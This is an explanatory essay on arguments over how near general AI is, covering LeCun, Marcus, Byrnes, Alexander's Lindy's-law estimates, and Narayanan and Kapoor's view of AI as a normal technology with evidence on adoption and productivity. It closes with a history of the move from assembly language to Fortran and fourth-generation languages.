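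LeCun has also argued that a language model's errors must pile up because it writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, a text of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 pieces and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Models trained to reason often notice a mistake and go back, and agents can run their programs and fix what fails. Some systems now work for hours, which contradicts the argument in this simple form.

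The point about the physical world has held up better, since success at mathematics and programming has little bearing on it. In September, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reported that LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His objection matters more if general AI must also do physical work, such as plumbing, than if it only has to do desk work.

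Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks instead that neural networks learn from examples without reliably learning the rule behind them. In the 1990s, he trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given the odd number 1111, such a network would typically produce 1110. It had learned each digit separately, and for the last digit it had learned to always output 0. A person who saw the same examples would infer the rule "copy whatever is there", which contains a variable and so works for any number. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with a system that handles rules and variables explicitly, as ordinary programs do.

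When the blogger Scott Alexander questioned this in 2022, Marcus answered "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he disputed the claim that Astra was AGI. He also has a public bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about which tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

Developers have partly done what Marcus asked for by giving models external tools. An agent that writes a Python program to add up a column is using a system that handles variables perfectly. Anthropic checked Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Lean, a program based on explicit rules. Marcus has claimed such combinations as support for his view, with some justification. But they also make his view a weaker reason to expect general AI to be far off, since adding the tools took only a few years. His objection still applies to everything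 the model does without tools, including deciding when to use one.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI modelled on the brain might work, also expects superintelligence to come from a very different kind of AI than language models. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead see language models as being on a smooth path to it. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues in detail for the narrower claim that a network can't become a continual learner by imitating one.

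Byrnes's main example is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It began with random parameters, and a rule adjusted them repeatedly as it played, so it kept improving without an expert to copy. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the design behind current language models, to predict this program's moves in the game *Breakout* while the program improves over a million rounds. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters, as they do with a language model before release.

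The second network may now be a good copy of a skilled player. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it played in ways that appeared nowhere in its training data. The original program would, because its learning rule would keep changing its parameters. The copy's parameters no longer change, so it would have to simulate another network going through millions of changes. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, though he grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it by searching all possible programs and finding the learning rule.

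He argues that the same is true of people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the process that changed him, at least not well enough to continue it for years in a field nobody has written about yet.

To test this, one could remove linear algebra, and everything based on it, from a model's training text. The developers would train the model and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it would fail at hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Nobody has run the experiment, but he gives a reason that depends on how a transformer works:

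1. The network calculates each new piece of text in a fixed number of layers, and each layer builds on the results of earlier ones.
2. Mathematical concepts build on one another too. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them.
3. If none of these concepts is in the parameters, the network has to build them all up from the textbook within its fixed number of layers, which Byrnes thinks is too few.
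4. The network can write notes, but when it processes them for the next piece of text, it starts again at the first layer with the same parameters. To a network that doesn't understand the textbook, the notes are simply more textbook.

A student would need weeks or months with the same books. Her brain would change as she read, so by the fourth week she could understand a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first.

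The fourth step attracted the most criticism. One reader argued that a good note can pass on what the last layers have worked out, because the first layers can use the note when the network works on the next piece. A model might also learn through reinforcement which explanations help it most. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and he didn't think any text could explain eigenvectors to such a network in a single run through its layers. The reader still thought it plausible that future models would manage this. The linear algebra experiment could settle much of the disagreement, but it would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch.

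Another reader pointed to a study in which a network that had imitated a learning program seemed to outdo it. Byrnes replied that if he watches a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat a video-game opponent, and then beats it himself in two tries, he has learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn. The reader conceded having misread the graph. Byrnes proposed a fairer test, in which the training data would stop before the learning program reached its best play, and researchers would see whether the imitator overtook it. Someone else built a small network that imitated a simple rule for choosing between gambles. It was trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning up to step 100. This is a real counterexample but a tiny one, and Byrnes's argument is about millions of steps that build on one another.

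Some researchers do want to change the parameters. In February 2026, the company Sakana published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network turns a document directly into a small adjustment to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means an open-ended process that can build on its own results for years and discover things nobody has shown it. The method addresses part of his complaint, since it changes the parameters. It is an open question whether thousands of such adjustments could add up to expertise.

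Byrnes's argument is also narrower than it may seem, because developers train current models by trial and reward as well as by imitation. When a reader asked why he discussed the models as if they only imitated, Byrnes admitted he had been sloppy in moving between several beliefs. He also believes that language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own parameters without outside help, but he declined to defend this at length and wrote "Time will tell!" He expects somebody will eventually invent true continual learning, in which a program updates its parameters.

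In March 2026, Byrnes cited an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts, however impressive their results. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is evidence against his view only if the proof introduced new concepts, because a correct proof can also come from a very long combination of known ones.

One of Byrnes's critics suggested that AI may be able to take over AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because the concepts that research needs are already in the training text. A model that could never have invented linear algebra might therefore still find the learning method it lacks. This is the strongest objection to using the argument to predict that general AI is far off, even though it is consistent with nearly all of the argument.

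### How long a new approach might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) argues that general AI could still be near even if LeCun and Marcus are right. He compares the new approach each would require with past discoveries. All of today's chatbots descend from the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and the transformer belongs to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. LeCun thinks the first general AI could come from within deep learning, so his view requires a discovery about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to add something to deep learning, which may require a discovery as big as deep learning itself.

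Alexander estimates how long such a discovery might take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for waits of unknown length. Suppose that the last discovery of that size was *T* years ago, and that today is a random moment in the wait for the next one. The share of the wait already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The discovery will come within *t* more years if that share is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the probability of this is 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*).

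For the transformer, *T* was 9 years when Alexander wrote in May 2026, so the chance of an equally big discovery within three years was 3/12, or 25%. For deep learning, *T* was 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years:

| Chance that the discovery has been made | As big as the transformer (*T* = 9) | As big as deep learning (*T* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
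| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander stresses the 25% row because three to five years is about the earliest that many believers in language models expect general AI. But the same rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized discovery takes more than 27 years. The calculation is a good answer to someone who is sure that general AI is distant because it needs a new approach, though it doesn't justify being sure that general AI is near either.

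The result also depends heavily on the starting event. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the first neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason step by step, in 2024. If the missing discovery is only as big as step-by-step reasoning, *T* is 2 and the chance reaches 25% after eight months. If it is as big as the multi-layer neural network of 1967, reaching 25% takes almost 20 years. Nobody can measure the size of a discovery that hasn't been made, so the estimate mostly reflects the choice of *T*.

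Today may also not be a random moment in the wait, since people are asking about the next discovery because the last one set off a boom. If people tend to ask early in such waits, the rule underestimates the remaining time. Alexander argues that the wait could instead be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI itself may soon help them. He therefore treats the rule's dates as the latest reasonable estimates.

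Karpathy told Patel that he had lived through two or three upheavals in AI in about 15 years, or one every five to seven and a half years. If they keep arriving at that average rate, but at random times, the chance of another within three years is roughly 33% to 45%, which is higher than Alexander's figure. However, an upheaval can change the whole field without supplying what general AI lacks. One of those Karpathy described was the turn to Atari games, which he considers a misstep.

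A discovery also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time building up computing power that they now have, so a new method could catch up quickly. A one-year delay would still reduce the 25% chance within three years to 18%, and a two-year delay would reduce it to 10%. If the delay were five years again, the chance would take eight years to reach 25%.

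Karpathy tested how much new methods achieve by themselves. He rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun had published in 1989, and 33 years of better algorithms let him halve its error rate. To go further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. Computing power is now plentiful, as Alexander says. The data may not be, because a system that learns from its own experience can't download that experience from the internet.

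The most important assumption is that one discovery will be enough. Suppose general AI needs two discoveries as big as the transformer, and nobody can start looking for the second until someone has made the first. If both waits follow the rule with *T* = 9, the chance that they fit into three years together is

∫₀³ 9/(9 + *x*)² · (3 − *x*)/(12 − *x*) d*x* ≈ 0.037,

or about 4%. Here *x* is the length of the first wait, the first factor is its probability density, and the second factor is the chance that the next discovery comes in the 3 − *x* years that are left. The combined chance reaches 25% only after about 12 years and 50% after about 28. If researchers could look for both at once, and success in one search told them nothing about the other, the chance within three years would be 25% of 25%, or about 6%.

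It matters whether one big thing is missing or several. Byrnes thinks the key is one thing, the way the brain's cortex learns. Newman lists memory, judgement and insight, which might require several discoveries or might all be symptoms of one gap. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, expects general AI to be a language model with extra parts attached. Karpathy similarly compares the transformer to a piece of cortex and says other parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, have no obvious counterpart yet. Smaller additions like these might arrive much faster than another breakthrough like the transformer, though many might be needed.

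Alexander also argues that the AI companies will change course quickly if they have to. Larger language models still give better results, so companies have little reason to pursue anything else. If larger models stop giving better results, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try alternatives that researchers have already proposed. He expects progress to then continue from where language models left off, at about the same speed. He concludes that the current trend is the best guide to the future even if language models fail before reaching general AI.

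This assumes that one of the existing proposals would work. If companies neglect other approaches while language models are succeeding, those approaches will be less developed when companies need them. Companies may also never realize that they need to switch. If its test scores and revenue rose every year, a company would have no reason to think its approach had reached a limit, even if its models still couldn't learn a job.

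Byrnes would agree with Alexander that the need for a new approach is no reason to relax, but he would not expect progress to continue smoothly. He thinks a system that learns as the brain does would do little that language models can't until it was nearly finished. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which a large company could complete in weeks. His critics expect a weak version to appear first and developers to combine it with language models, which would spread the change over a longer period. If Byrnes is right, general AI could be close without any sign of it in the progress of language models.

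## The view that AI will spread by degrees, with no point of arrival

Some people expect AI to change the economy gradually, one use at a time, over decades. They see little point in asking how near general AI is, because they don't expect it to arrive at a particular date. People who expect general AI soon and people who think something is missing from current AI both assume there will be such a date.

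The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduces the argument to a long causal chain between what AI can do and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so they worry less about how fast developers improve it.

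### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July, divides the chain into four stages. His example is software engineering:

1. **Capabilities.** Developers build better models. This stage is moving fast.
2. **Products.** Companies turn a model's abilities into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
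3. **Early adoption.** Programmers try the product and learn how to work with it. Many began by describing a program and accepting whatever the agent wrote, then found that serious software needs more careful methods.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan expects this to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

He can only guess what adaptation will look like. If agents could write ten million lines of code with few bugs, a company might have them write software for each team instead of buying a program that millions of people share. Customers might then do much of the work that software firms do now.

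Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first just replaced the engine with electric power, which gained them little. The benefit came when they gave each machine its own motor. *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) explains that they could then arrange the machines to follow the flow of materials instead of lining them up along a central shaft. Narayanan says this took 40 years and also required new ways of training and hiring workers. However, other technologies may take more or less time, and AI, unlike an electric motor, might help plan the reorganization.

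Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Narayanan and METR's Ajeya Cotra, examines one cause of delay. Narayanan thinks agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asks whether better models could instead learn in fields where data is easy to collect and apply that learning elsewhere. If they could, an agent might be useful in an unfamiliar office on its first day, and much of this delay would disappear.

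### Why no single day would mark the arrival

The atomic bomb was a clear milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and its use had immediate effects. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect general AI to have no such obvious arrival and no immediate effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people care about general AI because of its effects, while a definition has to describe the system. Whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter partly depends on what people allow AI to do. For example, AI can't take over a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. Benchmarks have a different fault, because developers can build systems that pass them but aren't useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to tell when general AI arrived only in hindsight.

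This argument is strong against definitions based on effects, but weaker against a definition such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which compares a system with professionals. Companies could try an agent on a large sample of real jobs. That would be slow and expensive, and it might miss problems that appear only in wide use, but it wouldn't require the whole economy to adopt AI first.

AI's abilities are also uneven. In their 2025 interview, Patel told Karpathy that he had expected general AI to take over a small task from consultants, another from accountants, and so on across office work. Instead, the revenue from selling other companies direct access to models came overwhelmingly from coding. Karpathy attributed this to code being text and to programmers already having tools that showed exactly what an agent had changed. Nobody had built the equivalent for presentation slides.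 Patel doubted that this fully explained it, because models also did badly at some tasks that involve only text, such as writing good flashcards. AI may therefore be able to do most of a programmer's work years before it can do most of a consultant's.

Narayanan also thinks that "AGI" conflates several kinds of progress. AI could build its own successor, think as people do, transform the economy, or far surpass human abilities, and none of these guarantees the others. He agrees with Brockman and Huang that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. But he agrees with the sceptics that humanlike AI is still a long way off, partly because models lack human creativity. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends naming the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything,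 such as fully automated AI research.

### From a good demonstration to a dependable worker

An agent that scores 70% on a test may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it useless for most unsupervised work. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

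His team therefore measured four aspects of reliability:

- whether an agent performs consistently;
- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings;
- whether it can tell if it has succeeded;
- whether people can undo the damage when it fails.

Accuracy rose dramatically across models that three leading companies released over about two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan reported these results two months before Astra's release, so they don't show how reliable Astra is.

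Karpathy saw the same gap at Tesla, where he led the work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. After a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he thought the technology was nearly ready. He now believes that each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. An agent that handles 1,000 customer requests a day gets 100 wrong at 90% reliability, ten at 99%, and one at 99.9%. By Karpathy's rule, going from ten errors to one takes about as much work as going from 100 to ten, though it removes only a tenth as many errors.

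### Blending into 2% growth

Karpathy expects AI to spread without visibly changing economic growth. He told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find them. Each spread so slowly that its effects blended into growth of about 2% a year, and he expects AI to continue that trend. In a call centre, for instance, AI might do 80% of the work while people do the rest and each supervise five AIs. Companies would increase the AI's share over time.

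Patel expects growth to rise sharply, perhaps to 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years instead of the 35 it takes at 2%. He argues that AI able to replace a person would add labour, as if billions of skilled people had joined the economy. Places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen have grown by more than 10% a year for decades, and the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% to 2%.

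Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over information processing that people used to do. He also distrusted the economic records from before the Industrial Revolution, and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump that had no precedent.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz finds Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because it seems to deny the premise that AI becomes generally capable. This criticism has some force because computers and phones took over only part of people's work and left them free to do the rest, which makes them weak evidence about a system that could do nearly all intellectual work. But Karpathy's prediction could still hold for a long time if AI becomes generally capable unevenly, one task after another.

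Narayanan and Kapoor are less definite about growth. They allow that general AI might eventually raise it to 10% a year, but think the slowest sectors would hold back the rest. They point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because it continued for decades.

Patel conceded that the Industrial Revolution didn't depend on one key invention. If he is right about its effect on growth, the economy changed enormously even though the change had no clear starting date. People can therefore accept that general AI will have no arrival date and still expect it to transform the economy within ten years.

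### What adoption, output and employment show

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate.

A firm can count as a user of AI while using it very little. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an earlier example in which about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

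Programming should show the effects of AI first. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use it as their test case because AI is most advanced there, programmers have adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that 802 developers produced 2.09 times the baseline number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). In September, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

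Narayanan and Kapoor explain such gaps by comparing a programmer's job to a sandwich. First somebody decides what to build, then somebody writes the code, and finally somebody tests it, delivers it and takes responsibility for it. AI speeds up mainly the middle part, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If coding is a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, total output is multiplied by

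1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding activity. With *f* = 1/3 and *s* = 2.8, output rises by 27%, close to the 30% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found for releases. The match may be partly luck, since 180% is their highest figure and more activity isn't quite the same as faster work. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 50%, because the other two parts would still take as long as before.

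Some of the decisions behind an agent's work can be hidden in its instructions. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google didn't say how many attempts it had taken to produce it. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

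The evidence on jobs is mixed. In a May 2026 essay that Kapoor discusses in the newsletter, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting the labour market slowly. Unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Narayanan adds that he and Kapoor examined companies that had blamed layoffs on AI, and all of them were under financial pressure. He also notes that there are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted they would be nearly extinct within five years.

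But rising employment doesn't show that a job is safe. Patel suggested that if AI did 99% of a job, the people doing the last 1% might become more valuable because the rest of the job depended on them. Their wages could rise until AI learned that last part, and then collapse. Karpathy didn't think this was happening in radiology, which he considered too messy a job to be a good example.

AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. In an August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Remote work could explain the gap instead, since many of the same jobs can be done from home and employers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they have to train remotely. To separate the two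 causes, researchers could compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

### How to tell whether the bottlenecks will last

People who expect general AI soon can accept nearly all of these figures, because adoption figures measure how people use AI, not what it can do. If a perfect AI employee had gone on sale in June 2026, the Census figure for July would have been much the same.

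They can also point to revenue. One reader of AI as Normal Technology accepted that adoption surveys can exaggerate how much people use AI, but thought the paper underestimated AI's spread, since AI revenue has grown faster than almost any before it. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July.

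Revenue is better evidence of serious use than a yes-or-no survey, because customers are paying. But it doesn't show whether they get finished work in return. The two companies' combined revenue is also only about a third of 1% of American economic output.

The strongest reply is that AI that can do whole jobs could remove the bottlenecks itself. Patel compares such AI to an experienced, intelligent immigrant. Nobody has to redesign the economy for her, because she finds a job or starts a company and works out how to fit in. Similarly, a company staffed by AI agents wouldn't have to persuade existing employees to change how they work.

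Narayanan answers that many limits lie outside the AI system. A new medical treatment may need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI designs it. This argument is convincing for medicine, but much less so for a company that makes and sells software. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that slow adoption doesn't limit everyone, since an attacker can use a new ability to cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adapt.

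Several observations could help to show which side is right:

| What to watch | If the bottlenecks last | If AI removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases and downloads | They continue to lag far behind coding activity | They catch up with it |
| Agents in unfamiliar firms | They need long adjustment in each firm | They become useful within days |
| AI revenue outside programming | It grows field by field, as firms reorganise | It rises quickly in many fields at once |
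| New companies staffed mainly by agents | They still need people to decide and deliver | They take customers from established firms with very few employees |

Economic growth would be the most direct test of Karpathy's prediction, but it would probably be the last measure to change. Narayanan thinks AI will behave like earlier technologies unless something breaks the pattern, and he names self-improving AI as a possibility.

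## How programming languages passed from one generation to the next

Programming languages advanced unevenly from one generation to the next, according to their builders' records, although people who compare AI with them often picture steady progress. Fortran won over scientific programmers within about a year of its release. Fourth-generation languages took over only part of business programming, and Japan's Fifth Generation project replaced almost nothing.

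### From assembly language to Fortran

Before 1954 almost every programmer worked in machine code or assembly language. According to Backus's *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), programmers saw their work as a creative art and were convinced that no machine could do it efficiently. The IBM team Backus led showed with its FORTRAN compiler that a machine could produce efficient code.

Programs meant to help programmers already existed under the name "automatic programming". For some people this meant writing short names in place of numeric codes, and for others, copying ready-made routines from a library. The larger systems imitated a computer that was easier to program than the real one, but programs ran five to ten times slower as a result. Some promoters claimed that their systems could understand what a user needed almost as a human would. Programmers who looked more closely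 often found that the systems did clerical tasks clumsily and had many exceptions to learn.

IBM had an economic reason to try again. A computing centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and a quarter to a half of the computer's time went to debugging, the search for errors in programs. If the programmers and the computer cost the same, writing and debugging programs took five-eighths to three-quarters of the budget. Backus proposed Fortran to his boss in late 1953.

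The team was writing for IBM's next large computer, the 704, which made the problem harder. Earlier machines used slow subroutines for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with very large, very small or fractional numbers), which made inefficiency in the rest of a program hard to notice. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times as fast. Suppose a program spent 100 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on bookkeeping, and an automatic system doubled the bookkeeping time. On an older machine, the program would take 120 seconds instead of 110. On the 704, where the arithmetic would take only 10 seconds, it would take 30 seconds instead of 20.

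Backus and his colleagues believed that customers might reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so they put most of their effort into the compiler and made up the language as they went along.

Much of the difficulty lay in how programs look up entries in tables. Suppose a table has 20 rows and is stored one column after another. To find the entry in row I and column J, a simple compiler would produce instructions that multiply by 20 every time. A good programmer moving along a row would just add 20, because the next entry was always 20 places away. The Fortran compiler could do the same once it had established from the surrounding program that I and J changed in regular steps. The team simplified this by considering only steps controlled by a DO statement, Fortran's instruction for a loop. Even so, the number of cases grew so fast with each extra dimension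 that they limited tables to three dimensions.

The 704 also had only three index registers, small, fast stores that tracked a program's position in its tables. The compiler's early stages wrote a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. A later stage simulated that program to estimate how often each part would run. The compiler then assigned the three real registers so that the busiest parts rarely had to move values between the registers and memory.

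The instructions the compiler produced astonished even the people who had written it. Some matched no statement in the original program, and the same DO statement could produce many instructions in one place and none in another. Backus thought no other compiler handled loops and tables as well until the mid or late 1960s.

The compiler took far longer to build than the team had expected. In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues told customers that it would be ready in about six months. Most of them were sceptical, above all about its efficiency. The estimate remained six months until IBM released the compiler in April 1957, more than two years later. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, put the labour at about 18 person-years and the compiler's length at about 25,000 instructions.

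One of the first copies of the Fortran compiler apparently reached a Westinghouse laboratory as an unlabelled deck of punched cards. The staff suspected what it was and guessed how to use it. The compiler reported a missing comma in their test program, which then printed 28 pages of correct results with a few layout errors.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes how much work the compiler could save. After a one-day course, a programmer wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler took six minutes to turn it into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer found one mistake, corrected it and had a working program. He thought the coding alone might have taken three days by hand. The compiler produced about 21 instructions per statement for this program, compared with an average of seven in 1958. Backus and colleagues warned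 that an example chosen by a system's makers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

The Service Bureau Corporation, which did contract programming, had better evidence because it kept careful records of many jobs. It found that each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. Coding and debugging had made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so a job that used to cost $100 would now cost roughly $44 to $63. The Fortran team had hoped to reduce coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been.

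Customers changed their minds quickly. In April 1958, a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that more than half used Fortran for over half of their problems, and many used it for at least 80% of their work. By that autumn about 60 sites had the compiler, and Fortran was producing more than half of their machine instructions. This last figure overstates the change, because at seven instructions per statement, Fortran could produce half of the instructions while programmers still wrote seven lines of assembly language for every line of Fortran.

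The team's 1954 report said that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which it failed to do. Because of that expectation, the first version did little to catch errors. Backus later called the expectation hopelessly optimistic.

The idea of a high-level language was also older than Fortran. Konrad Zuse finished designing one, Plankalkül, in 1945. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) lists nine more contributions between then and 1953. Laning and Zierler at MIT had a working compiler for algebraic formulas before Fortran, but it made programs run about ten times slower. Backus believed that languages like Fortran would have taken much longer to spread if they had not produced efficient programs. The 1958 survey fits his view, since customers who had doubted his claims adopted Fortran once they could run it.

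Backus also connected automatic programming with artificial intelligence. In his 1958 paper for a symposium on "the mechanisation of thought processes", he suggested that devising an efficient program for a stated task could be taken to require thinking. Progress in machine thinking would therefore improve automatic programming, which would in turn let researchers write the very long programs that machine thinking needed. Two IBM researchers were already using Fortran to write a geometry theorem prover, which they expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some users with such projects felt that they could hardly have written them in machine code.

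### Applications without programmers

People kept using the phrase "automatic programming" for decades. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who said it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. By 1980 most programmers had Fortran or its business counterpart, COBOL, and the new promise was that companies could do without them.

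The best-known version came from the consultant James Martin. Willison's *Application development without programmers* quotes the preface to Martin's book, where Martin wrote that application development had hardly changed for 20 years, "but now a new wave is crashing in". He meant fourth-generation languages, which leave the method to the computer. Clarke (1991), a review of software generations, repeats a comparison from Martin's seminars: a passenger can ask a taxi driver for a particular cinema, or for any cinema showing a certain film. Clarke adds that the passenger could also dictate every turn, or even every pedal movement. There are many levels between "how" and "what", and Fortran was already partway from "how" to "what", since a programmer could write SQRT without knowing how the computer finds a square root.

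Martin also proposed that a language should count as fourth-generation only if its users got results in at most a tenth of the time that COBOL took. Marketers turned this remark into a definition. Clarke found that improvements of this size were possible only in writing the code, for very simple procedures, and in comparison with a very naive developer.

The name of one British program, The Last One, was an even bolder claim. Tebbutt (1981), in *The Last One*, introduced it in the magazine *Personal Computer World* as possibly the last program a human would ever write. Its makers, David James and Scotty Bambury, worked in Somerset. The user supplied a design, and the program produced another program in BASIC, a simple high-level language, supposedly without errors. Two months later, Tebbutt reported in *Development of The Last One* that the magazine had tested it at length and found several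 things to improve, but still thought it remarkable.

Users of The Last One had to supply a design at the level of a flowchart, a diagram of a program's steps and decisions. To draw a complete flowchart, they had to decide what the program should do at every point, which is a large part of a programmer's job. Brooks thought flowcharts were nearly useless for design because programmers drew them after writing the program.

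Fourth-generation languages worked best where many programs had a similar structure. To produce a monthly report of sales by region in COBOL, a programmer has to write instructions to read each record, notice when the region changes, print a subtotal, and start a new page when the old one is full. Other reports need much the same instructions. A report generator already contains them, so the user only specifies the file, the columns, the order and the totals. Clarke notes that programs for entering data and looking it up also come in only a few forms. By the end of the 1970s, generators could produce many of these programs.

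Outside such tasks, the languages ran into several difficulties:

- Some used so much computing power that companies could not afford to run large, busy applications on them.
- Many could not let several people change the same data safely, or left security and recovery from failures to the developer.
- Most suited new, separate applications and worked poorly with the data and programs a company already had.
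- They sped up the writing of code, while analysis and design took a growing share of the work.

Even a suitable application usually had a few parts too complex for the generator, so suppliers soon had to let developers write those parts in an ordinary procedural language. Professionals mostly used fourth-generation languages for prototypes and small systems, and office workers used them more often, especially to look things up in databases. Clarke concludes that these languages were real progress but complemented the earlier ones. He also rejects Martin's comparison of programmers with telephone operators, whom automatic exchanges had made unnecessary. A telephone system always does essentially the same simple thing, whereas people keep wanting software to do something new.

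Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a more general reason to doubt the promise. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from expressing a program in a form that a computer can run, and essential ones, which come from deciding precisely what the program should do and how its parts fit together. He thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". For example, a payroll program needs a rule for someone who moves from part-time to full-time work while on sick leave. The company has to settle that rule whether a programmer then writes it in assembly language or in English.

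The work that remains limits the gain, as it does when AI speeds up only the coding part of a programmer's job. Removing every accidental difficulty would raise productivity tenfold only if such difficulties took up nine-tenths of the work. Brooks reports that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which would mean that the difficulties they removed had taken up at least 80% of the work. He thought this first step away from the machine had brought the largest gain, and predicted that no single development in the next ten years would bring a tenfold improvement.

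The reasoning is sound, but Brooks did not measure how much of the work was still accidental in 1986. He also separated the two kinds of difficulty more sharply than his own advice suggests. He recommended building quick prototypes because clients rarely know what they want until they have tried a version. A tool that makes prototypes faster to build speeds up expression and also helps the client decide what they want.

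Brooks accepted that a computer could sometimes produce a program from a statement of the problem alone, as in sorting or solving certain differential equations. Such problems can be described with a few numbers, and they have many known methods of solution and clear rules for choosing among them. These conditions also explain why fourth-generation languages worked well for reports and poorly elsewhere.

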